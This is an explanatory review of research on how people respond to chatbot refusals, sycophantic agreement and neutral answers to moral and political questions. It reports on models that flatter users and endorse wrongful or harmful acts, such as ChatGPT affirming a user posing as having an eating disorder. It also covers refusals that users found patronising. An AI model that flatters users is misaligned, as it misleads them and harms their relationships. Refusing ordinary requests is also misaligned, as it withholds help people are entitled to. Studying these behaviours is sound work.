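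One user mentioned during a conversation about ageing that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this patronising, and he began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. Another user, refused help during an online conflict, felt "kind of betrayed", although he knew he was dealing with a machine. He had expected the chatbot to take his side, so his complaint is about loyalty, which is close to what Malle and Ullman call moral trust. A refusal to judge Anna's weekend could disappoint her in the same way.

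Users distinguished hard refusals, such as a plain "I can't help with that", from soft ones that steer the conversation elsewhere. One woman said that hard refusals made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them because she could tell that something she had written had triggered the system. Soft refusals were "camouflaged" and, she said, polluted the voice that was supposed to support her. Her experience contrasts with the high ratings for partial compliance, although one person's account is weak evidence that other frequent users feel the same.

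Users suggested that a chatbot should attribute a refusal to its own limits, or ask what they meant before refusing. One liked how Replika, a companion chatbot, apologised that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". Li and colleagues found this kind of explanation, based on inability, in only 1% of refusals.

In the survey, the professionals rated examples of refusals more favourably than the users did, averaging 4.07 against 3.64 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Most of the professionals interviewed supported referring people to human help, since nobody can predict how someone in distress will take what a chatbot writes. Together, the two groups expected better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). The ratings are guesses about other people's experiences, and Tang and colleagues took the examples mainly from news reports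 and online discussions, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences.

### What people do after a refusal

There is little direct evidence on whether people rephrase, argue, leave or come back after a refusal. Zheng and colleagues' participants could not do any of these, because the chatbots gave one prepared reply to each request. Participants said they were less willing to use the chatbot again, but this was only a stated intention, and they had just encountered the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason for a refusal may affect whether people change their plans, distrust the model or reword the request, but they leave this for future studies.

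In the interviews, one man recalled getting angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, then later deciding it had been right. The user who had felt betrayed came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help him. After a refusal, a third user switched to Google's Gemini and got some guidance there. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had ever experienced a refusal while seeking support, so even a complete record of what they did next would be a small sample.

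### From harmful requests to moral questions

Most research on refusals concerns requests that might cause harm. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) criticized this focus and proposed studying a wider range of reasons for not complying. Zheng and colleagues took their risk categories from that work but used only the safety ones. None of these studies measured how people react when a chatbot declines to say whether they treated a friend badly, so applying the results to moral verdicts is an inference.

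Annoyance at a bare refusal probably carries over to moral questions, since participants disliked it across two studies and several kinds of request. It is less clear that a refusal would reduce trust in a chatbot as much. Someone who wants to recover their messages is sure a computer could explain how, but many people doubt that a machine should decide moral questions, as Bigman and Gray found. They might think better of a chatbot that admits it can't judge a friendship.

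The success of partial compliance may carry over least to requests for moral verdicts. A person who asks for facts often can't tell which ones a vague answer has left out. But if Anna asks whether she wronged Ruth and gets general remarks about how complicated friendship is, she can easily see that the verdict is missing. She also doesn't get the arguments that a balanced answer would offer.

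## 2025 and 2026: agreeing with users makes AI moral advice seem more credible

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Four days later it began withdrawing the update, which had made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT replied with aphorisms celebrating hunger.

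### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly with reward signals, which score responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky.

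Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction over the experts' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over such problems even if user tests looked good. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

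The episode suggests that a developer can go wrong by following users' approval, but it is weak evidence that users approved of the agreement itself. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much the testers liked it. Many users also complained once everyone had the new version, so there seems to be a limit to how much agreement people like.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

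Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of agreement directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They study what they call social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions, views and self-image. If Anna wrote that she thought she had done something wrong, and a chatbot replied that she had done what was right for her, it would contradict and flatter her at once.

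They first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral endorse what users say they have done or plan to do. They used three sets of prompts. The first contained general requests for advice. The second came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. This set included only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. The third described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

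| Prompts | Number | Humans endorsing the action | Models endorsing the action, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

(The 87% is the human figure plus the average difference of 48 points.)

The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o took the person's side and began by mentioning their intention.

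The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The 49 seems to be in percentage points, not a rate about one and a half times the human one, because it is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47. The first two numbers are the models' lead over humans in the first two sets, and the last is their rate of endorsement in the third. On general advice, the models' rate was more than double the human rate.

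However, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because their human coders could not reliably tell an implicit endorsement from a neutral answer. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. A balanced answer to Anna would not have counted. They found the same pattern when they included the other replies and classified them in different ways.

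The Reddit result has a different weakness. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told the models to answer only with the forum's abbreviation for "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong". A model that picked at random would have sided with the user half the time. To tell flattery from poor judgment, one would also need to know how often the models blamed people whom the forum had cleared.

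The preprint has slightly different figures, with an overall lead of 50% and a lead on advice questions of 47%. More importantly, it reports only two experiments on people. The Science version adds a third, with 801 participants, on whether it matters if people think the flattery comes from a human.

### What agreement did to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues preregistered all three experiments, which had 2,405 US participants in total and compared a reply that endorsed the user's behaviour with one that condemned it. In the first two, studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts. The forum had judged each author to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed, and its reply served as the sycophantic one. For the other reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its answer to agree with the forum, using a human commenter's arguments but keeping its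 own style. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

In study 3, participants discussed a conflict from their own past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. They had to have experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as excluding someone, as Anna did. Cheng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

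The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the endorsing reply than after the condemning one. Most of the scales ran from 1 to 7, but the trust scales, taken from Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, ran from 0 to 7.

| Measure | Study 2a: imagined dispute | Study 2b: imagined dispute, human or AI label | Study 3: own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
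| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Return intention | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

None of these differences is plausibly due to chance. Willingness to repair combines three questions about whether participants should apologise, do something to improve matters or change something about themselves. In the live chats, the agreeable chatbot reduced it by about 10%, from roughly 4.9 to 4.4, so both groups were still inclined to make amends. The effects were smaller for people's own disputes than for imagined ones, probably because people already have an opinion about how they behaved and know more about the dispute than the chatbot does.

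Cheng and colleagues also looked at the messages participants wrote to the other person. After a condemning reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating. They suggest that flattery may work by keeping people's attention on themselves, because the endorsing replies were much less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective.

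### Why the agreeable chatbot seemed more trustworthy

Myers and Everett found that people who agreed with an advisor tended to trust it more, but whether they agreed depended on what they already thought. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned the verdict each person received, so the difference in trust must come from the verdict or something that went with it. A favourable verdict raised performance trust and moral trust about equally.

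Vanity may not be why users trust a chatbot that agrees with them. Someone with good reason to think they behaved well has some reason to doubt an adviser who says otherwise. In study 3, the condemning chatbot was instructed to condemn everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues call the endorsing chatbot sycophantic, but nobody had independently judged the disputes in the live chats, so they could not know when it was agreeing more than the case warranted.

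The experiments also don't show whether agreement raises trust or condemnation lowers it, because no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. In the live chats, moral trust in the chatbot that told people they had behaved badly was still fairly high, at about 5 out of 7, judging by the 0.45-point difference and 9% increase they report.

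The chatbot's tone may also matter. In study 2a, half the replies used a neutral, machine-like style and half sounded like a close friend. The friendly style made no detectable difference to how far people felt in the right, but it did change how much the verdict affected moral trust. The coefficients suggest that the agreeable chatbot had an advantage of about 0.6 points in the neutral style, which almost disappeared in the friendly one. This assumes that the statistical model used the neutral style as its baseline, as is usual. The result only just reached significance, so the idea should be tested again. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Sun and Wang, who found that agreeing with users increased their trust when the model was less friendly.

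If this holds up, a chatbot could kindly tell Anna that she should have talked to Ruth first, and she might think as well of its character as if it had told her she did nothing wrong. But developers might struggle to build such a chatbot, because friendliness can make a model more likely to go along with users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test in which researchers added a user's mistaken belief to a question and checked whether the model switched to the wrong answer.

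### Flattery from a human and flattery from an AI

In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written all the replies. Participants who believed a human had replied rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher and reported 1.09 points more moral trust in the adviser. A favourable verdict raised moral trust by less, 0.68 points.

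As in Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment, the label had no detectable effect on people's judgments, in this case how right they felt they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship. People rate an adviser lower for being an AI, but this does little to reduce its influence on them.

Believing that an adviser is objective seems to make people more open to its verdict. Flattery did more to make participants feel they were right, and to reduce their willingness to make amends, when they considered the adviser more objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies the effect. But they measured perceived objectivity after participants had read the reply, so some people may have called the adviser objective because it had persuaded them.

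In their written comments, participants often described the chatbot that flattered them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, people who talked to the flattering chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the condemning one. Participants' impressions therefore didn't show whether a chatbot was neutral. Anna, who wants an outside opinion, could get a flattering answer and mistake it for one.

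### Why training rewards agreement

If users rate agreeable answers higher, training on their ratings will make a model more agreeable even if nobody intends it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot sides with people like Anna in half its answers, and that users rate those answers 5.5 out of 7 on average and critical ones 5.0. The agreeable answers score above the overall average of 5.25, so training makes them more common. Once they make up 60% of answers, the average rises to 5.3, but they still score above it, so training keeps making them more common.

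A reward signal other than user ratings can keep training from favoring agreeable answers. Suppose the main reward signal scores the critical answer 0.3 points higher because it is better advice, while user ratings score the agreeable one 0.5 points higher. If the main signal counts for 70% and the ratings for 30%, the critical answer wins, 0.21 to 0.15. At 60% and 40%, the agreeable answer wins, 0.20 to 0.18. OpenAI described something like this in April 2025, when a new signal weakened the influence of the main one.

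Two other accounts attribute sycophancy to the training process. *When the market asks no price* cites a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues, who argue that training produces sycophancy when endorsing a user's beliefs tends to earn a higher reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may tailor their answers to look better to human raters without improving the answers.

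Cheng and colleagues also argue that companies have a commercial incentive to keep chatbots agreeable. Their participants were more willing to return to the agreeable chatbot, so a company that made its product more critical might lose users. The researchers doubt that the market will solve this and recommend that regulators require tests for sycophancy before a model's release. Their argument relies on participants' willingness to return after one conversation, with a chatbot they had not chosen and could compare only with any AI they had used before. It also assumes that people would want more agreement than they already get.

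### Reddit as a yardstick

Most of the human answers in Cheng and colleagues' comparison came from popular Reddit comments, and the rest came from professional advice columnists. Neither group is likely to spare a stranger's feelings, which is why Maier and colleagues object to using Reddit as a baseline.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in Science in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University's School of Life Sciences accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between how a model behaves and what users do, and sees sycophancy as a predictable result of training on users' preferences. But Meng argues that highly rated comments may not reflect real social life, where people are also likely to flatter one another. Meng also warns, as quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic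 and so put people off using it.

In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right comparison depends on the role people want an AI to play. An editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider should not agree equally often, and people use one chatbot for all of these roles. They chose people with no stake in the dispute as the comparison because many users see AI as neutral and objective. They also report that judgments from paid online participants led to the same conclusion, which partly answers the objection about Reddit.

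Nobody in this exchange measured how friends respond. Ruth's and Anna's friends might each side with their own friend, and Cheng and colleagues agree that it is an open question whether close friends would differ more or less from a chatbot. If friends are just as flattering, the models' behaviour would look more ordinary, but the experiments would be unaffected because they compared one reply with another, not with a human baseline.

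### Choices after talking to a flattering chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) criticise the experiments for lacking a group that talked to no chatbot. Without one, researchers can see that endorsing and condemning chatbots lead to different judgments, but not whether either leaves people worse off than thinking alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann, of Carnegie Mellon University, gave about 1,500 US participants ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Others were moral, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much of a winner's prize to give the loser, or how much to contribute to a shared fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to decide on their own, talk for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talk with one instructed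 to make them confident in their leaning. For most decisions, their pay depended on their choice.

The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choice of people who leaned one way and the average choice of people who leaned the other. For example, suppose those who leaned towards sending the stranger a substantial amount send $1.80 on average, and those who leaned the other way send $0.60, a gap of $1.20. If talking to a chatbot changes the averages to $1.60 and $0.70, the gap falls to $0.90 and the choices have become less polarised.

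The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. But it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. The reduction was statistically detectable in ten tasks, and one task showed a detectable increase. Moral tasks did not differ detectably from the others. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 social and computer scientists to predict the results, and 82% expected the chatbot to increase polarisation.

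The more sycophantic chatbot reduced polarisation less than the ordinary one, and had no detectable effect compared with not talking to a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that flattery pushes people towards their first leaning, but that a chatbot also raises points they had overlooked, which usually influence them more. More than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. Talking to the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and more confident on questions with or without one.

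These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since in both experiments people stayed closer to their starting point with a more agreeable chatbot than with a less agreeable one. The remaining dispute is over whether using an ordinary flattering chatbot is worse than using no chatbot, and the two teams studied decisions that differ in an important way. Choosing how much to send to a stranger does not require admitting a fault. People who feel guilty about a friend may welcome an excuse more eagerly than they would welcome an argument about $3. When only one side has told its story, the chatbot also has fewer overlooked points to raise.

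Less polarised choices are not necessarily better. If people who lean towards generosity give less after the conversation and the others give more, the two groups' averages get closer, but someone who thinks generosity is a duty will see improvement only in the second group. A neutral chatbot and one that nudges everyone towards the same opinion would both reduce polarisation.

### How much agreement people want

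Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as people want. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

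*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in everyday tasks. It compared four versions of an AI: objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. Participants trusted the ordinary version most, rating it 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the objective one.

Participants also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Conversations were about the same length with every version, averaging about three and a half exchanges.

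People may want more agreement on personal subjects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with AI, and most of those who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI over a more balanced one. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, and did not mention the quality of its advice. So people can prefer a flattering chatbot without finding its verdicts more credible. By the end of the study, participants were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family.

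A chatbot with information about its user may also agree more than these experiments suggest. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 US students, then tested how several models answered requests for personal advice with and without that background. A profile summarising what the chatbot had learned about the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no detectable difference for GPT-5.1.

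### Warning labels

If flattery makes a chatbot seem more credible than it should, a warning might correct the impression. Lawmakers in the United States have proposed labels for chatbots, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether they work. All 2,610 participants discussed a dispute of their own with the same flattering version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat:

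- a basic label, stating that the chatbot was an AI and not human;
- a sycophancy label, warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong;
- an impact label, which added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot slightly less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The largest effect was on moral trust, which the sycophancy label reduced by 0.18 standard deviations. Neither label made people feel less understood or cared for by the chatbot.

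No label detectably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence, and that labels could give a false sense of protection.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mixed. The researchers planned to treat a label as ineffective only if the results ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The impact label met this standard for willingness to repair. Neither of the explicit warnings met it for feeling in the right, since the results were compatible with improvements of up to about 0.2. The estimated improvements, 0.08 and 0.09, were also close in size to the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity that the same labels produced. The labels may have had a small effect on both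 feeling in the right and perceived objectivity, but the experiment could detect only the effect on objectivity.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the labels didn't change. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but assume that it is right about themselves. The researchers would rather change the chatbot so that it presents several perspectives or asks questions before giving a verdict. Anna would then have to say what Ruth knew about the weekend before hearing whether she had wronged Ruth.

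## 2025 and 2026: when neutrality is trusted and when it is not

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend answers that set out several perspectives, but these will help only if people trust them. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people trust neutrality in other humans, who often avoid taking sides hoping to keep everyone's trust.

### People who stay out of it

Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires*, ran 11 experiments with 4,383 participants. They first tested what people infer when someone declines to take a side. In one scenario, somebody asks a county judge whether abortion should be legal, and he replies that the issue is very complex and he can't take a side at this time. Participants guessed the judge's private opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative).

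Across this and two similar scenarios, the average guess was +1.11 when the audience was mostly liberal and −0.89 when it was mostly conservative. Participants inferred opposite beliefs from the same words, apparently because they assumed that a speaker who agreed with the audience would have said so.

The suspicion reduced trust. In another scenario, a businessman considering a run for office is asked whether American football players should have to stand for the national anthem. Participants who shared his audience's view rated his trustworthiness 5.01 out of 7 when he openly opposed that view, but 3.25 when he said he couldn't take a side.

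It also affected a choice with money at stake. Participants stated their view on gun ownership, then picked a partner for a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by cheating. One partner had stated the opposite view and the other had declined to take a side, and 61% of participants chose the one who disagreed with them. But when Silver and Shaw assigned the partners, people cooperated about as often with those who had declined to take a side (70.5%) as with those who had disagreed (72.7%).

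Giving a reason helped. In a fifth experiment, 548 people imagined a gathering of friends who shared their view on gun control, where a new acquaintance either disagreed with the group or preferred not to take sides.

| What the acquaintance said | Trust (1 to 7) | Seemed informed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed openly | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Stayed out of it, not knowing enough | 5.04 | 2.79 |
| Stayed out of it, seeing good arguments on both sides | 4.97 | 4.69 |
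| Stayed out of it, to avoid politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Stayed out of it, with no reason | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Speakers who pleaded ignorance recovered the most trust but seemed much less informed. Someone who saw merit on both sides seemed better informed than the person who disagreed, and only slightly less trustworthy.

Silver and Shaw found two situations in which people were more forgiving of neutrality. Participants trusted a judge who called himself neutral on gun control more if he was about to retire (3.86) than if he was seeking re-election (3.19), and they no longer suspected the retiring judge of hiding an opposing view. In the second situation, a candidate told voters that she couldn't take a side on border security. Participants rated their trust in her at 3.04, but at 5.02 if they also learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral. A candidate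 who openly opposed them scored 5.21, and the difference between those last two ratings could be due to chance. People seem to object more to suspected concealment than to having no opinion.

Speakers don't seem to expect this reaction. Silver and Shaw asked 495 people to imagine needing their co-workers' trust to win a promotion while disagreeing with them about a political issue. If the issue came up over lunch, 62.8% said, they would try to stay out of it. About half of those who wrote a reply avoiding the issue gave no reason, which was the least trusted approach in the gun-control experiment.

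### What neutral people and their observers think

Adams, Ruttan and DeCelles found a similar mismatch in *Indifferent or Impartial?*, which covers another 11 studies. Kelly (2026) describes several of them in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*. In one, 600 people rated the morality of a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral about increasing immigration. They rated the neutral colleague as poorly as one who disagreed with them. In another, 605 people imagined a dinner guest giving an opinion on a safe drug injection site nearby. They saw a neutral guest as more strategic, conflict-avoidant, apathetic and indecisive than one who took a side. Adams told Kelly that people hope neutrality will make them seem empathetic, while others conclude that they lack a backbone.

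The penalty for neutrality depends on which quality people are rating. In a study of a Facebook post about affirmative action, participants rated a neutral poster less honest than one who disagreed with them (4.14 versus 4.64 out of 7), but about equally moral (4.20 versus 3.97). Fewer participants chose the "angry" reaction to a neutral post (2.6%) than to one they disagreed with (12.3%).

Adams and colleagues doubt that their results are explained by participants suspecting the poster of secretly disagreeing with them, because the differences in moral ratings remained after adjusting for what participants thought the poster privately believed. But participants rated the poster's private belief on a scale from completely against affirmative action to completely in favour. If the researchers used those ratings unchanged, the adjustment would largely fail to account for the suspicion Silver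 and Shaw describe, because a poster who secretly favours affirmative action agrees with some readers and disagrees with others.

### Whether the suspicion extends to chatbots

Both teams studied human speakers, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. A chatbot might escape much of the suspicion. Silver and Shaw's participants distrusted speakers who had something to gain by hiding their views. A chatbot, like the retiring judge, is not seeking votes, and Nyilasy and colleagues found that people tend to assume an AI has no ulterior motives.

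The counter-argument is that the company behind the chatbot wants customers on both sides of a political dispute, which gives it the same reason to be evasive that a political candidate has. Users who think of the company when they read a neutral answer may therefore suspect that the chatbot has a view that its developer has told it to hide. The chatbot would struggle to prove otherwise, because it has no private life in which users could find out what it really thinks.

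Suspicion might also depend on whether the user has already stated a view. If Anna only describes the weekend, a balanced answer contradicts nothing she has said. If she begins by insisting that she did nothing wrong, she may take the same answer as polite disagreement. An experiment could test this by giving people the same balanced answer before or after they state their own view.

Most of the human speakers also came closer to refusing than to giving a balanced answer. A chatbot that explains how the weekend looked to Anna and to Ruth is more like the acquaintance who saw good arguments on both sides, but it also states them. Silver and Shaw's results are therefore a better guide to how people would react to a chatbot that won't discuss a question than to one that discusses it without taking a side.

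### Why no answer is neutral in every sense

It is also unclear what a neutral answer would have to be. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no AI system can fully achieve it:

- Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks equally highly.
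- There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Saying or doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can verify neutrality completely, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to establish.
- Developers train models on text and human feedback that contain biases. Because models also generate answers partly at random, one that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer to a particular user.

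These arguments rule out an answer that is neutral in every sense, but some answers can still be more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways of approximating neutrality and judge each on five qualities: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and the user's freedom to get the information they want.

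| Approach | What happens | Qualities it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Usefulness, user freedom |
| Avoidance | It says something related without answering the question | Clarity, user freedom |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels the bias | Safety, fairness |
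| Uniform neutrality | It gives much the same answer whoever is asking | User freedom |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings are available | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality lacks just one quality, but its formal definition requires only that different users get similar answers, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same partisan answer would satisfy it. Reflective neutrality would repeat users' own views back to them, which is hard to distinguish from sycophancy on political questions.

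Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what this literature on moral advice calls a neutral answer. Its main difficulty is deciding which viewpoints are reasonable. Including too many makes an answer long and confusing, and giving a weak position equal space can make it look more credible than it is. Even a bare fact can seem partisan. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot gives the current share, the user may take it as a recommendation.

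Fisher and colleagues also question whether people want neutrality. They cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views, and note that users might see an attempt at neutrality as censorship. But they argue that neutrality respects people's right to decide for themselves and suits questions on which reasonable people disagree.

### Neutrality as balanced approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that earns as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. This avoids having to find a neutral point, since researchers can ask people on both sides what they think of an answer. Stray and colleagues borrow the idea partly from conflict mediation, where mediators stay neutral to keep the trust of both parties.

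Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 disputed US policy issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Each issue has ten questions, almost all from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on either side. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged the trade-offs.

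The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States, asked each for their position on four issues, and showed them one answer on each issue. Participants knew that an AI had written the answers but not which one. They rated each answer on seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings. About 19 people read each of the 1,600 answers, so the data are better for comparing types of answer than for judging any single one.

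The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement scores 0, strong agreement scores 1, and the three options in between score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The researchers average the scores for each side and then choose the most neutral answer in two steps:

1. They rule out any answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
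2. From those, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides.

They did this separately for each issue, but the averages across all 20 issues show how the method works.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Left after step 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
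| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

(Rounding explains why Llama's gap is 0.10.)

Grok's default answers and GPT's balanced answers have the same small gap in approval between the two sides. But both sides approve more of the balanced answers, so step 1 removes Grok's. Without that step, an answer that everybody disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral. The balanced answer has the smallest gap of the five left, so it is the most neutral. When the 20 issues were analyzed separately, it won on 12, and no other type won on more than three. Only eight answers were tested, and someone might write a ninth that both sides liked better.

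### Problems with using approval

An answer that readers approve of may still be false or unfair. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values partly for this reason. They expect readers to mark down misleading arguments for the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this.

Equal approval may also be the wrong goal when one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues reply that their measure counts a minority's approval as much as a majority's, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away. They also suggest including a viewpoint if enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it seems. Under that rule, a chatbot would have little reason to include the case against a prejudice that almost everybody in a society shared.

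The method is harder to apply to a private dispute. In Anna's dispute with Ruth, only Anna sees the answer and can rate it. A developer that collected ratings from users like her would measure only one side's approval.

### Which way the answers leaned

Liberals approved more than conservatives did of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The gap was largest for GPT, at 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conservatives' general distrust of AI is unlikely to explain the gap, because they approved of GPT's balanced answers almost as much as liberals did.

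The lean varied by issue. Most models' default answers did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the US Constitution should protect hate speech. Grok's average gap was close to zero partly because its answers did better with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Someone who asked Grok only about deportation would not get an even-handed impression, despite the near-zero average.

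People rated balanced answers slightly lower than answers written for their own side, at just under 0.70 compared with about 0.75. The gap was much larger on some issues, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. But when the researchers asked whether an answer was fair, agreement was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for those on the reader's side. Many people seem to consider a balanced answer fair but like it a little less.

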